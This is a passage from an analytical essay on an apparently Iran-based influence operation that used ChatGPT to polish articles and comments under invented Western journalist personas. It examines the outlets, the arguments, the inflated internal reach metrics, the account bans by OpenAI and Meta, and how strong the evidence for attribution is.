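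Who or what wrote the first drafts is also unknown. The simplest possibility is that the operators wrote them in English themselves. Almost 100 articles in fifteen months is fewer than seven a month, which one practised writer could manage, so the volume alone doesn't show that a machine drafted them. The operators could also have written in Persian and translated the result, used another company's chatbot to write the draft and ChatGPT to polish it, or paid real freelancers, as Peace Data did. Antoniuk writes that in another operation, which OpenAI reported alongside this one, much of what the Russian-run Social Research Center published appeared to be its employees' original research, with no sign that AI had generated it.

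Copying is also possible, though nobody has reported evidence of it in this case. Donovan's editors caught her copying by pasting sentences into Google. That test works only when the copied sentences are unchanged, and a thorough revision by ChatGPT would change most of them.

For the same reason, it is hard to tell from the published articles where they came from. In the Burke Institute case, by contrast, OpenAI could learn something about the writers from the institute's website. One article there referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and Germans call an alliance of the red, yellow and green parties a traffic-light coalition. An English or German speaker would be unlikely to write "Svetofor coalition", so OpenAI concluded that a machine had probably translated it from a Slavic original. The clue survived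 because nobody had edited the English. The Bogus Bylines operators had ChatGPT edit their drafts, which probably removed any literally translated Persian idioms.

The Burke Institute's operators had used ChatGPT mainly for posts that promoted the website, but the Iranian operators used it on the articles themselves, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell how much of the work ChatGPT did. The best evidence would be the original drafts that the users submitted to ChatGPT. Comparing them with the published versions would show how much of the wording came from the model, and any errors in the drafts might show whether the writers were thinking in Persian.

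## The articles, July 2025 to October 2026

The earliest article OpenAI identified came out in July 2025, a few weeks after a short war between Israel and Iran. Israel attacked on 13 June, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire began two days later. The war may have prompted the articles, but the only evidence is the timing. The operators could also have started before July, under names that nobody has connected to them.

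### Before and after the start of the 2026 war

Few articles appeared in the first eight months. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, starting the war that most of the articles were about. Mina reports that publication accelerated in March.

July 2025 to February 2026 is eight months, and March to early October 2026 is slightly more than seven. If articles came out noticeably more often in the second period, probably well over half of the almost 100 date from after the war began.

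Editors want columns about a war while it is in the news, so the same number of pitches could have produced more published articles. Or the operators may have sent more pitches, perhaps because a client was paying for more. The publication dates fit either explanation.

Before March the operators had to write about something other than the 2026 war. The Jerusalem Post found the Ericka Feusier byline on many articles about insecurity in Iraq and about American unemployment. It did not date them, but those subjects would have suited that earlier period. An editor in March would also have found a freelancer who had already written about Iraq more plausible than one whose first article was about the new war.

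Three of the articles have exact dates, and all three appeared under the Hoskins name after the war began. Middle East Monitor, a website based in the UK, published "Trump's Hormuz illusion" on 29 April, when petrol prices were a major issue in the United States. On 17 June it published "When peace becomes a media battlefield", which discussed a possible end to the fighting and cited a Reuters report on an agreement between Washington and Tehran. Сизов's link to the Port St. Joe Star's column on the cost of the war is dated 22 September.

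The latest article OpenAI found is from October 2026. OpenAI published its report on 8 October, so the operators were still getting work published about a week at most before they were exposed.

### How many articles and how many outlets

OpenAI's total of almost 100 articles includes syndicated ones as well as those that outlets published directly. The Straits Times quotes the company as saying it found them in "roughly a dozen online outlets". Syndication distributes one article to several publications, often through a service that editors already trust. If five newspapers run a syndicated column, it can add five to the total, although the operators wrote only one text and had to convince only the service. The number of different texts could therefore be well below 100.

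The operation is unlikely to have published fewer than 21 different articles. According to NPR, NBC News found that Middle East Monitor had published at least 21 articles by four of the personas. These were presumably different texts, since a website rarely publishes the same opinion article twice.

The total of almost 100 articles may also overstate how often the operators convinced an editor. Hoskins could post on Daily Kos without an editor's approval, and OpenAI may have counted those posts.

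Accounts of the case disagree more about the number of outlets. Radio Farda, the Persian-language service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, gives exactly 12, which looks like a rounding of OpenAI's "roughly a dozen". Mina writes "more than a dozen", which fits OpenAI's phrase if the true number was 13 or 14. Сизов gives at least 20, which is too many to be "roughly a dozen".

Сизов attributes that number to OpenAI, but a *Washington Post* journalist paraphrased it, and the paraphrase was then translated into Ukrainian. The translation has at least one mistake. The Florida column warned Americans about a bill they would still face after the fighting, but the Ukrainian text uses a word that means a draft law. Numbers are usually easier to translate correctly than puns and idioms, though, so the *Post* may have written "at least 20".

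It could have reached a higher number by counting differently. Anyone with the seven names can search for them, as The Jerusalem Post did when it found articles by Noah Lamington and Sophia Gonzalez. Such a search may find newspapers that took a column from a syndication service, or websites that copied an article without asking. But OpenAI's count already includes syndicated articles, so syndication alone doesn't explain the gap.

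"Roughly a dozen" outlets is the better figure because it is OpenAI's own wording. Reporters have named eight, which would be most of a dozen but fewer than half of 20.

Middle East Monitor published more than a fifth of the articles. The other outlets published an average of about seven each if there were 12 outlets in total, or about four each if there were 20. Without access to Middle East Monitor, the operation would have lost far more articles than it would have by losing an average outlet.

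### Which names appeared where

| Outlet | Byline | Known articles |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East Monitor | Hoskins and three other personas | "Trump's Hormuz illusion" (29 April 2026), "When peace becomes a media battlefield" (17 June 2026) and at least 19 others |
| Daily Kos | Hoskins | Posts criticising the war |
| Port St. Joe Star | Hoskins | A column on the cost of the war (22 September 2026) |
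| International Policy Digest | Lamington | "The Knesset Revolt Netanyahu Couldn't Prevent" |
| News-Register | Gonzalez | "When diplomacy becomes another weapon of war" |
| Eurasia Review, Common Dreams, IA Forum | Feusier | Articles on insecurity in Iraq and on American unemployment |

OpenAI described the outlets as small to medium and generally focused on international affairs, geopolitics and the Middle East. That fits Middle East Monitor, International Policy Digest, Eurasia Review and IA Forum. But Daily Kos and Common Dreams mainly cover American politics from the left, and the Port St. Joe Star and the News-Register are local newspapers for general readers, who may have had no particular interest in Iran.

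Hoskins is the best-known persona, but probably not the most productive one at Middle East Monitor. The site's author page, *Ervin Hoskins* (2026), lists the June article first and the April article below it. According to its metadata, the page was created on 29 April, the day the April article came out, so that article was probably the first under this name. If no Hoskins articles appeared there after June, at least 19 of the 21 articles NBC counted appeared under the other three personas' names.

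NPR does not name those three. They could include Michael Harrison, Jenny Williams and Alice Johnson, the only personas for whom reporters have not named a publication, but this is a guess.

At least one persona also wrote for Australians. Cedar News' *Iran-based operation used ChatGPT to create fake news, influence Australians* (2026) repeats a finding by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, that an Iran-based operation created a fake journalist who wrote articles and X posts about Australia's part in the war. Miller's *Iran-Based Influence Network Used AI to Impersonate Western Journalists* (2026) connects this finding to the seven personas and the nearly 100 articles. Miller writes for Iran News Update, a website hostile to the Iranian government, which describes the network as targeting Australia and exploiting divisions over the war.

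Neither names the persona who wrote about Australia. Lamington, who supposedly lived in New Zealand, is an obvious candidate, but a persona presented as an American commentator could also have written about Australia's actions. The documented articles deal mostly with the United States and its war, so one persona's articles on Australia don't show that the country was the operation's main target.

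### Five articles and their arguments

**"Trump's Hormuz illusion: Why American oil will not protect US households"** has the clearest thesis. The Strait of Hormuz is the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf, and before the war about a fifth of the oil the world consumes went through it. The column begins with a simple argument that President Trump supposedly relied on throughout the war. Judging by the title, the argument was that the United States produces enough oil to be safe from a disruption in the Gulf.

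The title's claim is right, at least about prices. An American oil company can sell its crude abroad, so a refinery in Texas has to pay roughly what a foreign buyer would. When supplies from the Persian Gulf fall, foreign buyers offer more, the refinery's costs rise, and drivers pay more for petrol even if every barrel came from Texas. In 2022, the United States exported more petroleum than it imported, but the average price of petrol still went above $5 a gallon that June, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

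Middle East Monitor illustrated the column with a news agency picture from 1 April 2026, about a month into the war. According to its file name, the average American petrol price had passed $4 a gallon for the first time since 2022.

American oil does offer some protection. A country with its own wells is less likely to run short of fuel, and part of the extra money drivers pay goes to American companies and their workers. But a household that doesn't own oil shares or work in the industry gets little of that money, so the word "households" makes the column's claim easier to defend. Many economists would have agreed with the claim.

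The outlet was an odd choice for this argument. Americans worried about petrol prices were unlikely to look for an explanation on a British website about the Middle East, and most of its readers probably opposed the war already. The article may have been more useful to the operators as a published sample to show other editors.

**"When peace becomes a media battlefield"** is media criticism. It opens with the claim that when a war gives way to diplomacy, "the battle rarely ends at the negotiating table". According to the column, the battle continues in headlines, in the choice of guests on news programmes, and in the emotional terms used to describe a possible peace to audiences.

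This is too general to be true or false in the way a claim about oil prices is. The checkable claim in the opening is about what the United States and Iran had agreed, and the column credits it to Reuters, a news agency most editors trust. The operators could take the facts from a reliable source and add only the interpretation, which leaves a fact-checker little to object to.

The argument also describes the operators' own work quite well, since they were trying to influence how audiences understood the war by supplying a guest commentator. The column advised readers to ask who was choosing the commentators and why, and readers had good reason to ask this about Hoskins.

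**"When diplomacy becomes another weapon of war"**, by Gonzalez, apparently makes a related argument, that negotiations can be used to pressure an enemy instead of to end a conflict. Iranian officials had complained of something similar since June 2025, when Israel attacked two days before a planned round of talks between the United States and Iran. Those dates are undisputed, but it is much more debatable whether anyone used the talks as cover for the attack.

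The News-Register put the author's name before the title, as newspapers often do with guest columns. Readers can then see that the opinion is the guest's and not the paper's, but the placement also made the false name more prominent.

**"The Knesset Revolt Netanyahu Couldn't Prevent"**, by Lamington, is about Israel's parliament and prime minister. The Jerusalem Post described it as an attempt to portray political insecurity in Israel. The newspaper objected to the article's purpose and emphasis, and its description mentioned no errors, which an Israeli newspaper would be well placed to notice. Israeli columnists also write often about Netanyahu's difficulties with parliament.

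The Jerusalem Post called the operation's output "hoaxes" in one version of its headline and "disinformation" in another. Those words fit the invented journalists, whose biographies were false, better than they fit the articles, because an article that stresses one government's problems is normally just opinion.

The Port St. Joe Star ran a column warning Americans that they would still bear the costs of the war after the fighting ended. That is a fairly safe prediction, since governments usually borrow to pay for part of a war and care for wounded veterans for decades.

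### What the articles had in common

The most common subject is the harm the war was doing to Americans. Сизов reports that many of the articles dealt with it, and two of the three dated Hoskins articles are about it. Feusier's articles on unemployment fit the same theme, whether or not they mentioned the war.

This is a sensible choice for anyone who wants Americans to oppose a war with Iran, because a reader can object to expensive petrol without liking Iran or knowing anything about it. The Iran-linked accounts that OpenAI reported in June 2025 had praised Iran's military strength and got almost no reaction. The five articles described above criticise the United States, Israel and the media, as plenty of Western writers do, and none has a title that praises Iran or its government.

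The biographies prepared readers for articles that took sides. Middle East Monitor's author page described Hoskins as "an American freelance writer, peace advocate and anti-war activist". Because this stated a strong political position, readers would not have expected neutrality and would have had less reason to ask about other motives. The false claim that Hoskins was American was probably the most useful detail on the page for the operators.

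### Sincere and insincere anti-war writing

Individually, the articles are very hard to distinguish from sincere commentary. A real peace activist could have written that American oil would not keep petrol cheap, cited Reuters, and sent the column to Middle East Monitor. Editors who tried to screen out such operations by judging a column's opinions would mostly reject honest opponents of the war.

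Comparing many articles could reveal more. Most of the seven personas' biographies professed an interest in human rights, and Iran's government violently suppressed mass protests in January 2026, an obvious subject for a writer on human rights and the Middle East. It would be suspicious if none of the personas criticised Iran's government in almost 100 articles.

A failure to mention Iranian repression would not be conclusive. Many sincere anti-war writers concentrate on their own government because they think they have some influence over it and none over Tehran, so the omission is ordinary in one writer. It would be harder to explain in seven supposedly independent writers, especially if some of them wrote regularly about abuses in other countries.

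Two of the titles may also point to a common origin. "When peace becomes a media battlefield" and "When diplomacy becomes another weapon of war" appeared in different outlets under different names, but follow the same formula, in which something peaceful turns into something warlike. One team, or one chatbot given similar instructions, could easily have produced both.

But headlines are weak evidence of who wrote an article. Editors often replace the ones that writers suggest, and many opinion pieces have titles that begin with "When". Hoskins's June column opens in a way that ChatGPT users may recognise, with a statement that something doesn't end in one place, followed by a list of three places where it continues. Human columnists wrote like that long before chatbots, which learned the habit from them. An editor who noticed all this in a single submission would still have had no good reason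 to reject it.

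## Social media comments and the operators' internal reports

The accounts that polished the articles also wrote short social media comments in Persian and English. According to Iran Journal, comments in the two languages often came minutes apart. The Persian comments gave the operators a second audience, because articles in English-language outlets were unlikely to reach people who follow the news in Persian.

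The short gaps suggest that the same people wrote for both audiences, perhaps by asking ChatGPT to make one point in two languages. But two colleagues sharing an account could have produced the same gaps.

Antoniuk writes that the operators generated the comments in batches. Readers and platforms easily notice identical comments, so an operator who wants to make it look as if twenty people object to something needs twenty different wordings, which a chatbot can supply in seconds. For an article, by contrast, the operators needed one good text and one editor's approval.

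Press accounts of the case refer to "social media" without naming the platforms where the comments appeared. Several of the seven personas had accounts on X, Facebook, Instagram or Threads, but the operators may have commented from other accounts, since angry replies in Persian would have looked odd coming from an American peace activist.

### What the comments argued

According to *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026), from the Israeli news channel i24NEWS, the comments mainly cast the United States as the aggressor, Israel as an ally that lets its partners down, and Iran as a victim resisting outside pressure. The Jerusalem Post adds that a smaller share dealt with American domestic politics.

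The ally that Israel supposedly lets down is presumably the United States. If so, the first two themes suit different readers. Someone who already sees the United States as the aggressor has little reason to care whether Israel is a good ally to it. The complaint about Israel would work better on Americans who support their country's foreign policy but want something in return. A columnist who argued both points would have to reconcile them, but commenters with different names don't need to agree.

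The operators' reasons for commenting on American domestic politics are less clear. They may have wanted to make an account look like an ordinary American's, since few people post only about Iran. They may also have wanted to aggravate arguments between Americans. The Iran-linked accounts that OpenAI reported in June 2025 seemed to do something similar when they posted about Scottish independence and Irish reunification. Or someone may simply have asked for those comments.

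The comments seem to have been cruder than the articles, whose arguments i24NEWS describes as often nuanced and not uniformly anti-Israel. One Hoskins article, in the online magazine Modern Diplomacy, criticised Itamar Ben Gvir, a far-right Israeli politician, and Washington's response to France's ban on his entry, but also expressed support for Israel's security. A balanced article like this is easier to get past an editor. Comments don't need anyone's approval before they appear, so the operators could praise Iran's resistance openly in them.

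Some of the comments promoted the operation's own articles. This was a sensible way to combine commenting with publishing, because a link to a real publication looks like something a reader wanted to share. It also required almost no resources, but it could bring the articles new readers only if people saw the comments.

### Replies to Iran International

Iran International, a Persian-language television channel based in the United Kingdom, stands out among the targets. Iran Journal reports more than two dozen series of hostile Persian replies to the channel's posts. i24NEWS writes of "dozens of batches", which is vaguer and could suggest a much larger number.

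Iran International began broadcasting from London in 2017 and is very critical of the Iranian government. Broadcasting inside Iran is a state monopoly, so a foreign channel in Persian gives Iranians news that the government can't edit, although it can jam the channel's signal and block its website. In 2022 Iran declared the channel a terrorist organisation. The following year, threats against its journalists forced it to leave its London studios for several months.

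Angry replies are very mild by comparison, but they appear directly below Iran International's own posts, where the channel's followers may see them. A viewer who finds a long row of Persian complaints under a report might conclude that many ordinary Iranians distrust the channel.

They also attacked the channel in English. i24NEWS found an article under the Gonzalez name in two left-wing American publications, LA Progressive and CounterPunch, the site that had published Alice Donovan a decade earlier. The article alleged that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had pushed Trump into the war. It also accused Iran International of helping create the impression that Iranians welcomed the attacks on their country.

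An American who believes that most Iranians want foreign help against their government will find the bombing easier to defend. The article and the replies both tried to discredit a channel that was a source of that belief, the article among Western readers and the replies among Iranians.

Some Iranians who oppose their government also dislike Iran International, in some cases because they think it favours Reza Pahlavi, the last shah's son. Hostile replies in Persian are therefore normal under its posts, and a reader could not have identified the operators' replies by their opinions.

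The number of replies was probably modest. The accounts in the June 2025 case asked ChatGPT for about a dozen posts at a time. If the Bogus Bylines batches were similar in size, two dozen would contain roughly 300 replies. Iran International has millions of followers, and a popular post can attract more replies than that in a day.

### A few likes, many from the operation itself

Antoniuk reports that the comments got relatively few likes, views or replies. Iran Journal reports that most got only a few likes, and that many of those likes came from the operation's own accounts. OpenAI put the comments in Category Two of the Breakout Scale.

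Likes from the operation's own accounts could have been meant to make comments more visible. Platforms often show popular comments first, so three or four early likes might lift a comment above others that have none. This would work best under a post with few replies, because under a busy post real users can easily give a comment hundreds of likes, and a handful from the operators would make no difference.

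The operators may also have wanted the likes for their records. A screenshot of a comment with four likes looks better than one with none, and whoever receives it can't tell who liked the comment.

Self-made engagement also makes an operation's reach harder for investigators to judge. In 2025 OpenAI reported an operation it named "Sneer Review". Its two TikTok videos had a combined 25,000 likes, and its main account's tweets typically received around 10,000 views each. But the operation had used ChatGPT to write many of the comments on these posts, so OpenAI warned that all the engagement figures could be unreliable. It put the operation at the low end of Category Three if the figures were authentic, and said it would lower the rating if most of the likes and views also turned out to be fake. The Bogus Bylines comments had so few likes that excluding the fake likes hardly changes the result.

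Mass commenting had failed before in another operation OpenAI described, "High Five", which posted at least thousands of comments on TikTok and Facebook. The operators wrote in their prompts that they wanted to inundate the comment sections on Facebook. Most of the comments OpenAI found online had no likes, shares or replies, and the rest had only single-digit numbers of them.

Likes are an imperfect test of a campaign like this. A comment can annoy or discourage people who read it without clicking anything. A campaign that aims to crowd out other opinions doesn't need likes, but it does need to fill a large part of the discussion. OpenAI judged that High Five had been at best partially successful at this, even with thousands of comments.

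### How the internal reports counted views

The operators also had ChatGPT help with internal reports on their work. Iran Journal explains that the figures they gave it to prepare measured success by the number of views of the posts they had commented on, not by the number of people who saw the comments. OpenAI called this misleading.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose that in one month a team leaves ten comments under each of 20 posts by a popular news channel, and each post gets 100,000 views. Suppose also that one viewer in 100 opens the replies, and one in ten of those scrolls far enough to see any of the team's comments.

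| Invented example | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Views of the channel's posts | 20 × 100,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Views in which someone opened the replies | 1% of 2,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Views in which someone saw a comment by the team | 10% of 20,000 | 2,000 |

The team would report 2,000,000 views for the month, although anyone saw its work in only 2,000 of them. It could raise the total to 20,000,000 by counting each post's views once for every one of the ten comments below it. There is no evidence that the Iranian operators counted the same views more than once.

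A better estimate of the share of viewers who read replies would reduce the exaggeration but would not fix the measure, because the channel would have had its 2,000,000 views even if the team had written nothing. The figure reflects the channel's popularity, so the team can raise it without improving its own work. If the team switches to posts with 200,000 views next month, its reported result will double, but its comments may reach fewer people because popular posts usually have more replies competing for attention.

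The measure makes no sense when the team is trying to discredit Iran International, because every additional person who watched one of the channel's reports would have counted as a success. The operators' results would have looked worse if the channel had lost half its audience, which they would presumably have welcomed. The replies may even have helped the channel slightly, since some platforms show a post to more people when it gets replies.

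The operators could have had more innocent reasons to record these numbers. Many platforms show view counts for videos but not for the comments below them, so the video's count may have been the only figure available. That count also helps in deciding where to comment. Marketing companies regularly report "potential reach", the number of people who could have seen something, and a client who understands the term can allow for it. The operators' reports became misleading when they presented potential reach as something the comments had achieved.

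### Why the operators exaggerated

The customer of a covert influence operation can't easily tell whether it is working. There are no sales figures to check, as there are for most businesses that advertise. Readers of a comment section are hard to survey, and public opinion about a war changes for many reasons. The customer therefore relies largely on reports from the operators, who have an obvious interest in reporting success.

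This would apply to a government office, where employees want to keep their jobs, as well as to a hired company that wants its contract renewed. OpenAI thought the operators resembled a hired company. Managers who receive an inflated figure may not object, since they probably have to report to someone above them. It is therefore unclear whether the reports deceived anyone. Everyone involved may have preferred a figure of 2,000,000 views to a smaller one, even if they understood that it meant very little.

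These incentives may help explain why the operators kept commenting. They published fewer than seven articles a month on average, and an editor could refuse any of them. But they could produce comments every day, and each one under a popular post added to the total. A team judged by that total would have good reason to continue even if hardly anyone read its comments. ChatGPT reduced the effort needed for both the comments and the reports.

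The Jerusalem Post quotes OpenAI as saying that the Iranian operators and the Russian operators in the same report both used "questionable or outright deceitful methodologies" to make themselves look more effective. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI warned that the Russians' claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value" because the group had claimed credit for events it did not cause.

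An investigator can disprove a false claim of credit by finding out who caused the event. The error in the Iranian figures is harder to detect because each number may be accurate. A superior who checked the view count of an Iran International post would find that it matched the report, but the check would not show that the report wrongly credits the commenters with those views.

Investigators also have to avoid helping the operators. If OpenAI had published the view totals as the campaign's reach, the operators could have told their next client that an American company had confirmed their success. Nimmo made a related point in August 2024, after OpenAI banned an earlier group of Iran-linked accounts. Axios' *OpenAI deactivates ChatGPT accounts linked to Iranian disinformation operation* (2024) reports that he told reporters to stay alert but calm, because posting material online is very different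 from reaching an audience with it.

Internal reports are still useful evidence if investigators treat their claims as leads. The Russian claim about tricking schools in Peru would have been weak evidence by itself, but OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press. The Iranian operators' choice of measure also suggests that their comments weren't popular. They wanted to look successful and could see how many likes their comments had, so they would probably have reported those likes instead of other people's view counts if the comments had done well.

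## Discovery, account bans and the question of who was behind it

Iran Journal writes that one of the seven names, "Michael Harrison", had attracted attention months before OpenAI published its report, when Meta stopped an Iranian influence campaign in March 2026.

### Meta's March report and the name Michael Harrison

Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) includes a detailed study of an "early-stage" Iranian influence operation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the report's publication date as 11 March, when the war was eleven days old.

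This is probably the network that The Record describes, since Meta caught it before it had gained a large following. Meta removed about 300 accounts and pages, which had posted criticism of Israel and of American policy in the Middle East. The operators had started on X in 2024 and expanded to Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2025. About 41,000 accounts followed the Instagram personas, but real users hardly reacted to them. David Agranovich, Meta's director of global threat disruption, told reporters that operations like this one often build credibility and relationships before introducing political messages.

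Meta detected and disrupted the network late in 2025, but the public didn't hear about it until March. Iran Journal seems to have conflated the two dates. If Harrison belonged to this network, the operators probably lost his Facebook account before the war began.

But Meta also reported another Iran-linked network at about the same time. Novruz (2026), in *Meta removes Iran-linked network targeting Azerbaijan in latest threat report*, counts more than 700 accounts and pages in it. Iran Journal does not say which network used Harrison's name. The smaller network is more likely, because it dealt with Israel and the United States and reached Facebook in the same summer that the first Bogus Bylines article appeared. An American commentator would also have been an unlikely choice for influencing people in Azerbaijan.

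These are only resemblances, and Michael Harrison is a very common name, so two teams could have invented him separately. If it was the same Harrison, Bogus Bylines was part of a larger operation, and its operators knew that Meta had already caught some of their accounts.

Harrison's name may also have helped OpenAI find the operation. Meta's report has a section on sharing threat indicators, which are details such as account names and web addresses that help other companies recognise the same operators. OpenAI could have looked for users who asked ChatGPT about Harrison, and one of them had requested his professional biography. This is a guess, and OpenAI could have found the accounts another way.

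### The August bans and the October report

By August 2026 OpenAI had banned all the ChatGPT accounts it had connected to the operation, according to Iran Journal. Mina reports that Meta removed Hoskins's Instagram account the same month.

The timing suggests that the two companies were sharing information, as they had before. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes how OpenAI shared what it knew about an earlier Iranian operation, after which Meta confirmed that the one Instagram account OpenAI had found was connected to an Iranian network.

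Meta could also have found Hoskins by itself. On 27 August it said it had removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts linked to people in Iran, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). Hoskins's account might have been one of the 31. But those accounts posted memes against the Republican Party, and some posed as everyday Americans, which doesn't sound much like a freelance writer promoting columns. Nobody has publicly connected Hoskins to that network.

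OpenAI published its report on 8 October and said it had given information about the operation to the relevant authorities. Antoniuk notes that the company did not identify any of the publications, so reporters had to find them by searching for the names.

At least five weeks passed between the last ban and the report, during which anyone who received a pitch from Hoskins had no public warning about him from OpenAI. The FBI had similarly tracked Alice Donovan without telling the editors who were publishing her. OpenAI had some reasons to wait, since its investigators were still finding articles in October and an early warning would have given the operators time to delete material. But the bans only took away a writing tool. The operators could still use the personas' email addresses, published work and goodwill with a dozen editors until OpenAI published its report.

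### Why articles kept appearing

The Hoskins column in Florida is dated 22 September, at least three weeks after the last ban, and the latest article OpenAI found is from October.

The simplest explanation is that the operators had submitted these articles before they lost their accounts. An editor can hold an opinion piece for a few weeks, and the Florida column reached the newspaper through a syndication service, which adds another delay. Its subject, the costs Americans would face after the war, would still have been topical months later. OpenAI also counted syndicated copies, so the October article could be an older one that another website had republished.

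This explanation works less well for commentary on the week's news. If an October article discusses an event from late September, the operators can't have finished writing it in August. Comparing the late articles with the news would be an easy way to test the explanation.

The operators may instead have switched to another company's model. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that operators can "hop between models", and gave the example of an operation exposed by Anthropic, whose operators were linked to one that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. A team that needs its English corrected can switch chatbots in a few minutes. It could also run a free model on its own computers, and then no AI company would have any record of the work.

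The people behind Bogus Bylines could also use new ChatGPT accounts. The operators of Storm-2035 came back after OpenAI banned them in 2024, and OpenAI can ban only the accounts it finds.

The operators may instead have carried on without AI. Part of "Nine-emdash Line", a Chinese-origin network, was still active on X after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts, a discovery OpenAI credits to the Philippine news site Philstar.com. But those operators mostly needed short posts, and a long English column is harder to write without help. Even so, an editor who had already published a persona's work several times might have forgiven a few clumsy sentences.

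A slow editor would be enough to explain one column in September. If ten new articles appeared that month, the operators had almost certainly found another tool. The least likely explanation seems to be that they worked without AI, because other chatbots were free and the team had used one for about a year.

### How strong the evidence for Iran is

Several kinds of evidence place the operators in Iran, and they differ a lot in strength.

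| Evidence | Who could check it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT accounts that appeared to originate in Iran | OpenAI | Strong, but outsiders have to trust OpenAI |
| Location information on Hoskins's social media accounts | Anyone who looked while the accounts were online | Fairly strong, for one persona |
| Prompts mainly in Persian | OpenAI | Moderate |
| Hostile replies in Persian to Iran International | Anyone who could identify the accounts | Moderate |
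| Harrison's name in a campaign that Meta stopped | Meta | Weak, unless it was the same Harrison |
| Articles against the war | Anyone | Very weak |

The operators used VPNs, so OpenAI could not rely on the apparent location of their connections. It may have caught moments when someone forgot to switch the VPN on, or used other account data, such as a phone number. Companies rarely explain this in detail because doing so would teach future operators which mistakes to avoid. Outsiders therefore see OpenAI's conclusion but not most of its reasoning. To its credit, OpenAI doesn't always sound so sure. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) calls that operation only "likely" Iran-linked, although its users also wrote in Persian.

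The platform location data on Hoskins's accounts is valuable because it does not come from OpenAI. Platforms can get a user's location wrong, commonly because of a VPN, but a VPN normally makes someone in Iran appear to be somewhere else. Someone in Paris or Tirana would have had to make their location look Iranian deliberately, which would have been strange for a persona who was supposed to be American.

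Iran has long blocked Facebook, Instagram and X, so most people there use a VPN to reach them. Some officials and journalists have unfiltered connections, and their accounts are more likely to show Iran as the location. An Iranian location on the Hoskins account may mean that the person running it had official access, but it could also come from one careless login without a VPN, through a network that happened not to block the site.

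The use of Persian in the prompts rules out most of the world's influence operators, but not people outside Iran. Millions of Iranians live abroad, and people in Afghanistan and Tajikistan speak varieties of the language. According to its former members, the exiled opposition group behind the Heshmat Alavi articles did its online work in Albania. Still, the prompts are better evidence than the language of a public post would be. Operators may choose a language to mislead readers, but they had little reason to do so with a chatbot over many months.

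Opposition to the war is almost no evidence of who ran the operation, because millions of Americans shared it. The attacks on Iran International are stronger evidence, because few people outside the Iranian government and its supporters would go to the trouble of harassing a Persian-language channel in London. Some exiled opponents of the government also dislike the channel, but they would be unlikely to write comments that present Iran as a victim resisting outside pressure.

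Together, these pieces of evidence are much more convincing than any one alone. An exile group could explain the Persian prompts, and a Western anti-war group could explain the articles, but neither would explain why both OpenAI's data and Hoskins's social media accounts pointed to Iran. The operators were very probably in Iran, but none of this evidence shows who employed them.

### What OpenAI said and what the headlines said

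OpenAI wrote that it could not identify who was behind the operation, but that the activity "appeared consistent with a commercial actor running a for-hire influence campaign", as quoted by NPR.

"Consistent with" means only that the evidence does not contradict an idea, and the same evidence may also fit others. A government office could also write in Persian, run seven personas and produce monthly reports full of large numbers. OpenAI presumably had some reason to think of a company first. The internal reports may have seemed written for a customer, or the range of subjects may have looked like a list of orders. But the sentence is an impression of how the operators worked, and OpenAI did not present it as a finding about who they were.

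Many headlines were less careful:

| Outlet | Wording | What a reader would infer |
|---|---|---|
| i24NEWS | "Iran-based network" | The operators were in Iran |
| Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty | "Iranian operatives" | They were Iranians, perhaps agents |
| The Jerusalem Post | "Iran made fake journalists" | The government did it |

i24NEWS chose the most accurate wording. Langmoen and a co-author used "operatives", as did NPR. The word can mean anyone who carries out an operation, but many readers associate it with spies. In a headline about propaganda, a country's name normally means its government, so The Jerusalem Post effectively made an accusation against Tehran that OpenAI had not made. Euronews' *Iran and Russia used ChatGPT for propaganda by ‘fake journalists’, OpenAI says* (2026) did the same and attributed the accusation to OpenAI. The Middle East news site Al-Monitor summarised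 the report as showing how easily "state actors" can exploit AI tools.

OpenAI's evidence does not show that Iran's government ordered the articles, though the headlines may turn out to be right. The government had an obvious interest in them, and it is hard to think of a private customer who would pay for fifteen months of them. A foreign client is possible, but the attacks on Iran International would be an odd thing for one to commission.

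NPR, Antoniuk and Iran Journal quote no response from the Iranian government. Readers would have learned very little from a denial, since a government would deny paying for the articles whether or not it had.

### What it would take to name someone

Investigators would need different evidence to name a company, its client or a state.

Naming a company would require evidence connecting the accounts to an identifiable business. An employee might have paid for a ChatGPT subscription with a company card, used a work email address, or logged in from a device that also ran the firm's ordinary marketing accounts. An AI company or a social network can sometimes find such a mistake in its own records. In May 2024, OpenAI identified STOIC, a company in Israel, as the source of a for-hire campaign. KQED reports that Meta also banned the firm from its platforms and sent it a cease-and-desist letter.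 Such a letter would probably have little effect in Iran, but naming the company would let other companies look for the same people.

The client is harder to find because it may never touch the accounts. Proof would have to come from a contract, a payment, messages between the two sides, or someone who was involved. In the STOIC case, *The New York Times* reported about a week after OpenAI's report that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign, and it relied on officials and documents. The ministry denied it, and OpenAI's account data could not have settled the matter.

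Accusing a state requires showing that the client was part of the government or acted on its orders. This can be unclear even when the client is known. A ministry or the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, would be a clear case, but a state-funded foundation or a politician's office would be harder to classify. A company may also have both private and government customers. In 2021 the US Treasury sanctioned the Iranian company Emennet Pasargad over an attempt to interfere in the 2020 American election. Prosecutors charged two of its contractors and said the company was known to have worked for the Iranian government.

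Governments have powers that OpenAI lacks, such as intercepting communications or demanding records from banks and email providers. It took a criminal investigation to identify Russian military intelligence as the service behind the Alice Donovan persona. The information OpenAI gave the authorities might lead to a similar identification, but that could take years, and an intelligence agency may know who was responsible and keep it secret.

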